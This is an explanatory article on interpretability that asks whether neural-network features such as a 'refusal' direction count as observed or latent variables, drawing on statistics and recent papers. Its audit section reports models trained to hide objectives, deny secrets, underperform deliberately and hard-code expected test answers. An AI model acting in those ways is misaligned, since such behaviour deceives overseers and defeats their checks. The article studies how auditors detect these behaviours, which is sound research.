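# Observed and latent internal features in interpretability research

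## What is recorded and what is inferred inside a neural network

Interpretability is the area of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Much of the current work examines the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers search these numbers for features, which are properties they believe the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "the model is about to refuse". Anyone who can run the network can record the numbers, but the features are not labelled, so researchers have to find them through calculation and experiment. Statisticians call variables that appear in the data "observed" and variables that have to be inferred "latent". It is not obvious how this distinction applies to a neural network, since every number inside it can be inspected.

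### From an input to activations

Most networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind present chat assistants. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer k as two additions:

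h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Here hₖ₋₁ denotes the vectors output by the layer below. For each position in the text, the attention step, Attn, computes a weighted mixture of information from the positions available to it and adds the result to the vector there. The multilayer perceptron, MLP, then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, adds constants, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original length. The equations omit a rescaling step, layer normalisation. Because every layer only adds to the vector, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP steps have added so far. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for each possible next token.

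An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes at one point for one input. A neuron is one hidden unit, and its activation is a single number. In a transformer, neurons are usually the units in the middle of an MLP. Each neuron in the original transformer's MLPs computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron with weights (1, −1) and constant 0.5 has the activation 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 on the vector (2, 1). On the vector (1, 3), the sum is 1 − 3 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the activation is 0.

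A direction is a vector of length one in the space of possible activations. To compute an activation's score along a direction, we multiply their matching coordinates and add the results. For example, if two neurons have activations 2 and 1, the activation vector is (2, 1), and its score along the first neuron's direction, (1, 0), is 2. The network's design fixes the direction for each neuron, but researchers have to choose any direction that mixes several neurons. They began doing so because, as Barez and colleagues recount, single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person. One explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons.

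Researchers log activations with hooks, small functions that run when the computation reaches a chosen point and can copy or change the value there. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), an experiment on what language models can report about their own computation, used temporary hooks and left the models' weights unchanged. Packages such as *nnterp* (2025) give researchers one interface to the internals of many different transformers. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes a hook system for large models whose parameters are spread over several devices. The system must also avoid counting an activation twice when the software discards it to save memory and later recomputes it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that storing a model at lower numerical precision changes its activations. A log is therefore an exact record of one copy of a model on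 one input, and it is not available to customers who use the model through a chat window.

### Observed and latent variables

In statistics, an observed variable has values in the data set, while a latent variable appears only in the analyst's model, and the analyst estimates it from the data. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, found no single definition of a latent variable that covers every use. Under his own definition, whether a variable is latent depends on the sample.

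Factor analysis, which Charles Spearman developed in 1904 to study intelligence, is the classic case of inferring unrecorded variables from recorded ones. Suppose 1,000 students sit ten exams, producing 10,000 recorded marks. A psychologist proposes that two abilities, verbal and mathematical, lie behind the marks, and models each mark as a weighted sum of the two plus an error. The expected mark in astronomy, for example, might be 10 × verbal + 6 × mathematical. Neither the abilities nor the weights are recorded, so the psychologist estimates both from the marks by searching for the values that best reproduce the correlations between exams. The search has no unique answer, because the psychologist can rotate the two factors and adjust the weights to match without changing any prediction. The psychologist needs an argument from outside the marks to justify calling one factor "verbal ability".

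The usual reason for positing a latent variable at all is local independence, which Bollen counts among the most common definitions. The idea is that the observed variables go together only because the latent variable influences all of them, so that among cases with the same latent value the association disappears. For observed variables Y₁ to Yₙ and a latent variable η:

P(Y₁, …, Yₙ | η) = P(Y₁ | η) × … × P(Yₙ | η)

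Lazarsfeld and Henry's 1968 book on latent structure analysis includes an example with 1,000 people and two journals, A and B. The last column gives the number who would read both if reading one were unrelated to reading the other.

| Group | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (1,000) | 260 | 240 | 140 | 360 | 200 |
| High education (500) | 240 | 160 | 60 | 40 | 240 |
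| Low education (500) | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 | 20 |

Of the 1,000 people in the sample, 50% read A and 40% read B. If the two were independent, we would expect 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 200 people to read both, but 260 do. Within each level of education, the number who read both is exactly what we would expect under independence, 500 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 240 at one level and 500 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 20 at the other, so education accounts for the whole association.

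The survey recorded education. Without it, the analyst would have only the top row, and could still propose a hidden split of the sample into two groups within which the journals are independent. But many splits would work. For example, one group of 500 could have the counts 245, 105, 105 and 45, and the other 15, 135, 35 and 315. These add up to the same top row and satisfy local independence just as exactly (500 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 245 and 500 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 15), yet this is not the split by education. A latent variable can therefore fit the data perfectly and still be the wrong one. Statisticians call a variable identifiable if the evidence determines it, up to harmless changes such as swapping the names of the two groups, and data on only two journals are not enough to identify this one.

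### Value, score and meaning

Now suppose that at some layer a prompt produces the activation (2, 1). Real activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two will do. A researcher has a direction, (0.6, 0.8), with the label "refusal". One common way to get such a direction is to average the activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts that it answers; averages of (1.6, 1.8) and (1.0, 1.0) would give exactly this one. The score of the new prompt is

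2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

People use the word "feature" for the vector, for the number 2.0 and for refusal, which are quite different things. The vector (2, 1) is a recorded value. The number 2.0 is a score that the researcher computed, and the network may never compute it. Given the direction, though, the score follows from the vector with certainty, by arithmetic. Bollen quotes the statistician Peter Bentler's definition, under which a variable is latent only if no manipulation of the equations can express it in terms of observed variables alone. The score is not latent by that definition, although it does lose information, since the activation (0, 2.5) also scores 2.0.

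The claim that the score measures refusal is a hypothesis about what the score tracks across prompts, including untested ones. It can be false even when the score is calculated correctly. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example. T is 1 when a concept is present in a text and 0 when it is absent, and N is another attribute, also 0 or 1, that tends to occur with the concept. One score equals T, and a second, mixed score equals T + 0.5N. The mixed score is 1 or 1.5 when the concept is present and 0 or 0.5 when it is absent, so both scores rank every positive case above every negative one. Both are therefore perfect on the usual test of accuracy, even though a change in N alone changes only the mixed score.

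Klein used the activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B to compute scores for how a restaurant review rates the service. In the training reviews, opinions of the service and the food mostly agreed. Among the scores whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best, edits that changed only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service, so these scores did not measure service alone.

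In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found different directions for harmfulness and refusal in three chat models, although earlier studies often assumed that the refusal direction encodes harmfulness. When they asked the models whether a harmless request might do harm, pushing activations along one direction or the other could produce opposite answers. Models mostly refuse harmful prompts and answer the rest, so on ordinary prompts a high score along a direction could indicate either harmfulness or refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that even a direction that controls refusal may not be the only or the complete representation of it.

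Published definitions differ on whether a feature is recorded or inferred. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write that "a feature is simply a subspace" of a representation computed from the activations, and they treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues make meaning part of the definition. Their feature is a geometric structure whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) instead defines features in terms of the input. It considers defining them as any function of the input, as concepts that humans understand, or as properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It uses the last definition, which it describes as slightly circular.

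Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend distinguishing a representation's vehicle (the internal item that carries information) from its content (what the information is about). In an earlier post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, Williams points out that one well-known paper uses "feature" in both senses. Features "are connected by weights" in one place, and neurons recognise "dog related features" in another. The distinction is useful, but scores need a separate category, because a researcher picks the direction being scored and can pick one that carries nothing the network uses. Here, "feature" means a property that someone claims a network represents internally, in a neuron, a direction or a larger subspace, so a claim about a feature always includes a claim about meaning.

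### Four uses of "latent"

Researchers use the word "latent" for both inferred and recorded quantities. Some interpretability papers keep the statistical sense. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), on how to read probe results, treats a latent variable as something to infer from evidence that may be too noisy to identify it. Machine-learning researchers also call the space of hidden-layer activations "latent space", and in *LatentDiff* (2026), a method for comparing collections of images, the "latent vector" is the activation itself, a recorded list of numbers.

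Work on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as sums of learned directions, uses "latent" in yet another sense. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines a latent as one element of the learned set, together with the weights that detect it and the weights that write it back. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 425,984 latents across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, and software can compute the activation of each one exactly. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reserves "latent" for the learned direction and "feature" for the true concept on which the model operates. This nearly reverses the usage in statistics, since the latent can be computed and nobody has observed the feature. Writers on AI safety call goals or capabilities latent when they are dormant and appear only under the right trigger.

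From here on, "observed" and "latent" have only their statistical meanings. A variable is observed if a researcher can read its value from the available record without uncertain inference, and latent if the researcher must infer its value from other records using a model that could be wrong. The directions a sparse autoencoder learns are called dictionary features here.

### The methods, and where the views part

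Five methods supply most of the evidence about features:

- A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a labelled property from activations.
- Attribution divides the credit for an output among inputs or internal units.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.
- Patching replaces an activation with one from another run and measures how the output changes.
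- Steering adds a chosen direction to activations in order to change behaviour.

Each of them returns numbers as definite as the 2.0 above. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the possibility of running a sparse autoencoder on every token and logging which of its units are active. Everything in such a log would be observed, even if it covered millions of units, but the names given to the units would be hypotheses, open to the same doubts as the label "refusal". The log also would not show which units affect the output, since *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) stresses that a model does not always use the information researchers can find in its activations.

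Researchers largely agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what it means to call the refusal feature latent rather than observed. The label may describe the researcher's access, so that someone with fuller records or better instruments could observe the same variable. It may describe the feature itself, which would exist in the network before anyone looked, like an undiscovered planet. Or it may reflect the method, which could create the feature it infers. In that case, another method would have produced a different feature, and neither would be a discovery.

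## The view that status depends on the researcher's access

On one view, whether a variable is observed or latent depends on who is studying it and what records they have. A neuron's activation is observed for an engineer who logs it and latent for a customer who sees only the model's replies, although the network computes the same number in both cases. A refusal feature would then be latent only relative to a particular researcher and record, so two laboratories could classify the same quantity differently without either being wrong.

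### Conditions for an observed variable

In *Latent variable theory* (2008), the psychologist Denny Borsboom argues that the difference between observed and latent variables is "purely epistemic", meaning that it concerns what we can know about a variable, not what kind of thing it is. A variable is observed only if we can infer its values from the data with certainty. This requires the relation between the variable and the data to be deterministic, causally isolated and of equivalent cardinality.

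A school attendance register is a simple example, in which the teacher marks each student P for present or A for absent. The relation between attendance and mark is deterministic if every present student gets a P and every absent student gets an A. It is causally isolated if nothing except the student's attendance affects the mark, so a friend answering to the student's name would break this condition. Cardinality is the number of distinct values, and here the two marks match the two states. If the school wants to know how many minutes late each student was, two marks are too few, and lateness stays latent even if the teacher never makes a mistake.

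Suppose a hook copies a neuron's activation to a file. The copying is deterministic, and nothing else affects the entry. Whether the entry meets the cardinality condition depends on how the file stores numbers. If the file keeps two decimal places, activations of 1.501 and 1.503 both become 1.50, and nobody can recover the original from the file. At full precision, the logged activation meets all three conditions.

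The same model can produce slightly different activations for the same prompt, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can therefore change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different chips can add in different orders, and so can the same chip when it processes a different number of prompts together. The log is exact for one run, but it is only an approximate record of "this model's activation on this prompt", because that activation has no single value.

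The refusal feature does much worse on these conditions. The variable here is whether the model represents a prompt as one to refuse, and the data are the scores along the refusal direction, such as the 2.0 in the earlier example. Borsboom's first condition concerns the step from refusal to score, not the arithmetic from activation to score, and nobody has a rule for what the score must be when the model represents a prompt as one to refuse. Causal isolation is doubtful too, since the score could also respond to the harmfulness of a prompt, much as Klein's "service" scores responded to opinions of the food. The score can take thousands of values, but we can't check whether its cardinality matches that of refusal until someone settles whether refusal is a yes-or-no matter, a matter of degree, or several different states that happen to produce similar replies.

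Borsboom concludes that psychological variables should count as latent until proven observed, and the same default seems right for features. However, it does not apply to everything called refusal. Refusal behaviour is a fact about the model's reply, and anyone who can read the reply can usually tell whether the model refused. Despite a few borderline replies, a record of refusal behaviour comes close to meeting the conditions, but a record of scores does not.

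### The same variable in different studies

Bollen defines a latent variable as one with no "sample realization", or recorded value, for at least some of the cases in a given sample. Suppose a team runs 1,000 prompts on its own copy of a model, with hooks that record activations, and sends another 9,000 to the same model through a service that returns only text. A neuron's activation is then observed for 1,000 cases and latent for 9,000. If the team later runs the 9,000 prompts on its own copy, the activation becomes observed for every case, although the neuron itself has not changed.

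Bollen's own example is temperature, which was latent until accurate thermometers were invented and which we now read directly. Thermometer readings still contain errors, but he considers them negligible compared with the errors in social science, so a reading can be treated as the temperature. The small differences between chips can probably be neglected too, at least where they are tiny compared with the differences between prompts that a researcher wants to explain. He also rejects defining a latent variable as one that nobody could ever measure, because applying that definition requires knowing what people will invent. A researcher can therefore call refusal latent today even if someone observes it in ten years.

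Taken alone, this definition lets too many variables count as observed. A researcher could compute scores for 10,000 prompts, label the column "refusal", and claim to have recorded values of refusal for every prompt. Bollen would not accept this, because in his examples the answers to a self-esteem questionnaire are only indicators, and self-esteem stays latent however many answers there are. But the definition gives no way to distinguish a column of values from a column of indicators. Borsboom's conditions do, so the access view needs both the definition and these conditions. A variable's status can then change from one sample to the next, but the variable becomes observed only when the new record determines its values with certainty.

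On the access view, latent variables can still be real. Bollen prefers to leave open whether they are, and suspects that the question has no answer. Borsboom is a realist about measurement. Freiesleben (2026) explains in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that Borsboom thinks a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Such an attribute can still be latent, because other things can affect the scores too. Someone who accepts the access view can therefore believe in a refusal feature that nobody has yet observed, or doubt that it exists.

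### What researchers can identify depends on what they can do

So far access has meant having a record, but Joshi and colleagues add the ability to act on the system. In their example, one iron filing is magnetised and another is not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, and only a magnet tells them apart. They use the psychologist James Gibson's word "affordance" for what an interaction makes it possible to discover, and argue that a network's activations may also contain structure that only the right interaction reveals.

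The argument depends on equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that a researcher cannot tell apart with the interactions available. "The left filing is magnetised" and "the right filing is magnetised" are in the same class if the researcher can only weigh the filings, but the researcher can tell them apart with the magnet. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value under every hypothesis in a class and different values in different classes. The researcher can then work out the quantity without knowing which hypothesis in the class is true.

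Suppose a language model reads a set of reviews in which every positive review is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant. A direction for sentiment and a direction for topic could rank these reviews in the same order. Even a researcher with every activation at every layer could not tell from this data which of the two a direction tracks. A handful of positive restaurant reviews might settle it. Joshi and colleagues describe the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it will not recover them separately.

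Two researchers with identical logs can have different access if only one of them can write new prompts or patch activations. A variable can therefore stay latent for a researcher who has recorded everything that happened, because the distinction the researcher wants to draw may require variation that was absent from the recorded prompts.

Joshi and colleagues also offer a more ambitious, structuralist reading. On this reading, two descriptions of a network that behave identically under every available interaction are equivalent for the researcher's purposes, and there is no further question of which one names the true features. Similarly, a point on a map can be described by east–west and north–south coordinates or by a distance and an angle from the centre, and the geometry is the same either way. Joshi and colleagues point to a tradition in which science gives us knowledge of relations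 and not of things in themselves. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, for instance, argued that the entities in scientific theories come and go while certain relations between quantities survive. Joshi and colleagues contrast this tradition with a picture they call "platonic", in which there is one true list of latent factors and a good method comes close to it. People who look for latent factors often assume this picture.

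The magnet example supports the first claim better than the second. One filing was magnetised before anybody fetched a magnet, which suggests that detecting the difference depends on the interaction but the difference itself does not. A structuralist can answer that "magnetised" only means "would move if a magnet came near", which was true of the filing all along. If that is right, the corresponding facts about a network, such as how its replies would change if someone steered it along a certain direction, also hold before anyone runs the experiment, and they hold for every researcher. A researcher's access affects only whether they can discover these facts. Someone can accept this and still reject structuralism.

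### One feature at five levels of access

Joshi and colleagues group interventions by what a researcher can change: inputs, activations, learned representations or parameters. The table below uses a similar grouping but also includes what a researcher can read. Its example is refusal in a single chat model, shown from the least access to the most.

| Access level | What the researcher can read | What the researcher can change | What the researcher still has to infer |
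|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The reply, including whether it is a refusal | The prompt | How close an answered prompt came to a refusal |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each possible next token, such as "Sorry" | The prompt | What inside the model raises or lowers that probability |
| Activations | The vector at each layer and its score along any direction | Activations, by patching or steering | Whether the score measures refusal or something that usually goes with it |
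| Weights | All of the above on any prompt, and the parameters that write to or read from a direction | The parameters, by editing or further training | Whether the direction means the same on prompts nobody has run |
| Training data | The refusals from which the model learned | The data, by training the model again | Which examples gave rise to the direction, and what the model generalised from them |

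Anyone who has the weights can run the model and attach hooks, so the weights row includes the access listed in the rows above it. Access to training data is separate, since a researcher might have either the data or the model without the other. A researcher can't read the refusal feature itself with any of the access listed.

The top of the table also combines different levels of access. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, use "black-box" for any method that feeds tokens to a model and samples what comes next. This includes using an ordinary chat window, prefilling (writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue), and sampling from a half-written user message. Many customers cannot do the last two. Methods that need the model's internal states are "white-box". Cywiński and colleagues note that outside auditors generally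 have only black-box access to models before release. For these auditors, the activations in a developer's logs are therefore latent in Bollen's sense.

### What outputs alone determine

Output probabilities contain more information about a model's interior than one might expect. In the last step of a transformer, the network multiplies its final vector h, of length d, by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores, one per token, which the network then converts into probabilities:

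y = Wh

A vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens or more, while d is often a few thousand, so y is much longer than h. Every y is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so the score vectors can span at most d dimensions, however many prompts we try.

For example, suppose a toy model has three tokens and width d = 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The final vector (2, 1) gives the scores (2, 1, 3), and the vector (1, 3) gives (1, 3, 4). The third score always equals the sum of the first two. Someone who sees only the scores can notice this and infer that the width is probably 2, because two numbers are enough to generate all three.

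For a real model, the researcher collects more than d score vectors from varied prompts and counts how many are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Rounding makes this count inexact, so the researcher looks for the point at which further dimensions contribute almost nothing. If the service returns probabilities instead of scores, the researcher can take their logarithms and subtract one fixed token's value from the others, which cancels the unknown constant that the conversion introduces. These steps are harder when the service returns only the few most likely tokens.

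The final vectors themselves remain undetermined. Take any invertible matrix A, that is, any linear transformation that can be undone. Then

Wh = (WA⁻¹)(Ah)

so a network with the matrix WA⁻¹ and final vectors Ah would produce exactly the same outputs. In the toy model, let A add the second coordinate to the first. The vector (2, 1) becomes (3, 1), and the rows of the new output matrix are (1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The scores are 3 − 1 = 2, 1 and 3, as before. Nobody can tell from these outputs whether the first coordinate of the final vector was 2 or 3.

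If the same researcher also has W, they can solve the equations, so a variable that the outputs cannot identify becomes computable for the same prompt and network. In the original toy model, the first two scores are the final vector. The width changes status in a similar way. A researcher with only the outputs has to infer it, and the inference is very good but depends on the last step having the form assumed here. A researcher who has the weights can look it up. These cases fit the access view best.

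They also give the structuralist reading a precise meaning. In the original network, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives the vector (2, 1) a score of 2.0. In the transformed network, the weights (0.6, 0.2) give the vector (3, 1) a score of 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0. The score stays the same even though the vector's coordinates and the weights depend on which description we choose. It is still unclear what the score measures. Joshi and colleagues point out that the same kind of remixing affects autoencoders, which learn to rewrite activations in new coordinates. If the only aim is to reconstruct the activations accurately, any invertible remixing of the new coordinates does equally well. A researcher with complete activations therefore still has to work out which coordinates have a meaning, which is a version of the earlier problem with outputs.

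### Audits with and without access to internals

If status depends on access, we might expect investigators with more access to discover more. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask investigators to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two games with human teams. In the first, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams detected a model's hidden objective, which concerned reward hacking (earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring). In the second, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform.

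Games like these cannot isolate the value of any one kind of access. Four teams are few, people differ in skill, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. If one team gets both the activations and the training data and another gets neither, it is also unclear which of the two made the difference. The first team may find a hidden objective easily by searching the documents used to train it into the model, and its success would then have little to do with interpretability.

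Later comparisons replace the human teams with language models, which can repeat an audit as often as necessary. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret and deny knowing it. One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another answers personal questions as if it knew the user's gender. They reasoned that a model must represent its secret internally to act on it, so white-box methods should be able to find it. In selected examples, the gender model's activations did point to "female" while its reply denied knowing the user's gender. White-box methods consistently raised the auditor's success, but less than prefilling, in which the auditor starts the model's answer with "My secret is:" and reads how the model continues.

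Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They trained all the models not to confess. The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, always has an ordinary chat interface and in most conditions gets one extra tool. It makes ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeds if any is right. Since only the extra tool changes, it is easier to tell what caused a difference in success than in a game between teams.

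With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best three tools were all black-box, with success rates of 51.6% to 58.0%. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them on the target and returns all the results. White-box tools helped on some targets. They raised average success from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Steering towards honesty lowered success the most, to 22.3% overall, because steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

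The comparison measures how useful each tool is to one particular agent. It does not show that activations contain less information than outputs, because the outputs are computed from the activations, and the activations at that step determine whatever the outputs reveal on a given prompt. The tools also differ in how much work they do for the agent, and the black-box tools without a helper model did no better than chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues add that all their main results come from variants of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with behaviours instilled by narrow training, which may leave unusually clear traces inside a network.

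The successful black-box tools also make the levels in the table less distinct. One model in the test gives only positive feedback to researchers from the company Anthropic. When the agent made this model write the user's side of a conversation, the users it wrote claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to the hidden behaviour. The model had in effect reproduced part of its training data. Likewise, asking models to continue raw text without a chat format worked best on those that had learned from documents. With the right prompts, an investigator who has only outputs can therefore recover parts of a record that belongs at the bottom of the table. This favours Joshi and colleagues' version of the access view, where interactions count, over a version based only on which files a researcher may open.

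### Why complete records have not made features obvious

An opponent can grant all this and still object that features differ from the other examples. Hidden width, final vectors and neuron activations stop being latent once the researcher has the right file. But anyone can download an open model, record every activation on any prompt, and patch or steer at will, and still not be able to read the features directly. If lack of access made features latent, this much access should have made at least some of them observed.

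A record can contain something its reader cannot read. A third model that Cywiński and colleagues trained receives an instruction, such as to reply in Polish, written in Base64, a public code that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. They chose an auditor that could not decode Base64, because decoding would have made the secret trivial to find. The instruction is observed for anyone who can decode it, because each string corresponds to exactly one message. An auditor who cannot decode it has the same string but has to guess what it means. Researchers may likewise have complete records of activations without knowing how to decode them.

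Records are also less complete than they seem. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. Researchers with full access to the weights can run any of these prompts and log the results, but they can do this for only a tiny fraction of them. The claim that a direction measures refusal also covers the prompts they have not run.

People and agents can miss a pattern in plain English as well as in activations. In *AuditBench*, one model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. A sparse autoencoder flagged dictionary features labelled as concerning the format of such problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Another model becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. The agents received plain-English summaries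 that described exactly this, but they took it for flattery and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues comment that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy, while coming up with the right one among a great many is hard. The fact that a pattern is not obvious is therefore weak evidence that the record does not determine it.

These replies help, but they stretch the meaning of "access". The word first meant what a researcher may read or change, and it now also covers knowing the code, having run enough prompts and thinking of the right hypothesis. If it comes to cover everything a person might need in order to know a variable's value, then "latent variables are those to which we lack access" becomes true by definition and explains nothing. To keep the view informative, we have to limit "access" to the items in the table and accept that a variable can remain latent at every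 level of access.

On the access view, then, the refusal feature would become observed if someone established a relation between refusal and the activations that met Borsboom's three conditions, including on new prompts. The view doesn't predict whether such a relation exists. Base64 meets the conditions because its designers fixed the code before anyone used it. Nobody designed a code for features, and knowing what a researcher is permitted to access doesn't establish whether training has produced one in the network anyway.

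## The view that features exist in the model before anyone finds them

Realists about features hold that training gives a network definite variables that it uses to compute, and that calling a variable "latent" only means nobody has located it yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. Because realists claim that latent variables are real, which the access view leaves open, they need to explain what these variables are and how a researcher could tell them apart from other descriptions that fit the same activations.

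### Why training might produce features

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a network would form features. A language model learns by predicting the next token. Different texts refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or in another language, but similar text can follow each phrase. A model that has a shared response to these phrases can apply what it learned from one to the others. Training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors, so the model tends to learn distinctions that reduce them and does not learn distinctions that never affect its predictions. On this account, the feature lies in the weights, which dispose the network to respond to certain inputs, so the feature exists even when nobody is running the model.

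Beckmann and Queloz's main example comes from a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues of the model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder found a direction that responded to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. Its strongest activations occurred only when the input concerned that bridge, rather than bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers amplified the direction, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and even named it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. The autoencoder had learned only to reconstruct activations from few directions, which did not require this direction to control what the model talks about. A realist therefore infers that the autoencoder had found something the model already used. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether sparse autoencoders generally find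 a model's genuine features.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The most common proposal about the form of features is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The idea became popular in 2013 through work on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", which suggested that a single direction represented gender. But the pattern was less general than early tests suggested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in those tests and under 30% in a larger one.

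Lee and colleagues distinguish two versions of the hypothesis, following a 2024 post by Smith, who criticised the strong one:

- The weak version holds that some of the features a network uses are linear directions.
- The strong version holds that all of them are.

Many researchers go further and treat the network's whole computation as such features acting on one another, which also requires the strong version. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong version. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, researchers found the days of the week arranged in a circle. A circle needs at least two directions, because a single direction can only rank the days from low to high. A ranking that started on Monday would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours.

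This evidence is not conclusive, because a circle can also come from adding up simpler parts. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that linear features that often occur together can produce elaborate shapes, and that the calculation need not use those shapes. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on how to state the hypothesis. Some mean only that each feature has a direction, while others also require that doubling a feature's strength doubles its contribution to the activation.

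The weak version has plenty of supporting examples, but Lee and colleagues point out that evidence for one feature in one model doesn't carry over to the next feature or the next model. It is also hard to refute, because a search can fail by looking for the wrong feature. Researchers tried to read the state of the board from the activations of a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% in a middle layer when the probes instead tested whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. The first probes had targeted the wrong feature, and their low accuracy could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

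This result also supports realism. The researchers began with the distinction that seemed natural to them, but a different one fit the activations far better. That would be odd if features were just whatever researchers chose to look for. Realism doesn't require features to be linear, though. If the network uses a circle to represent the days of the week, the circle is as real a feature as any direction.

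### More features than neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with d neurons could hold at most d features. The early evidence came from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which trained small networks on artificial features, so the researchers knew in advance what there was to find. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) summarises the main result. A purely linear network of width d keeps only the d most important features, but a network with a nonlinear step can keep more because that step filters out some of the interference between overlapping directions.

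Suppose a layer has only one number, x, to represent two features with strengths z₁ and z₂, neither of which is ever negative. Let x = z₁ − z₂. To read the first feature, the network takes x but replaces it with zero if it is negative, and to read the second it does the same with −x. If z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 0, then x = 3 and the readings are 3 and 0, as they should be. If z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 3, then x = −3 and the readings are 0 and 3. But if both features have strength 3, then x = 0 and both readings are 0. The scheme works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

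The toy model experiments showed that training can produce superposition when the data consist of sparse features, but they did not show that language is made of such features. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, partly because neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts for other reasons.

Later theory clarifies how many features a layer could hold. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that people often conflate. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. They are linearly accessible if a probe can recover each strength as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates.

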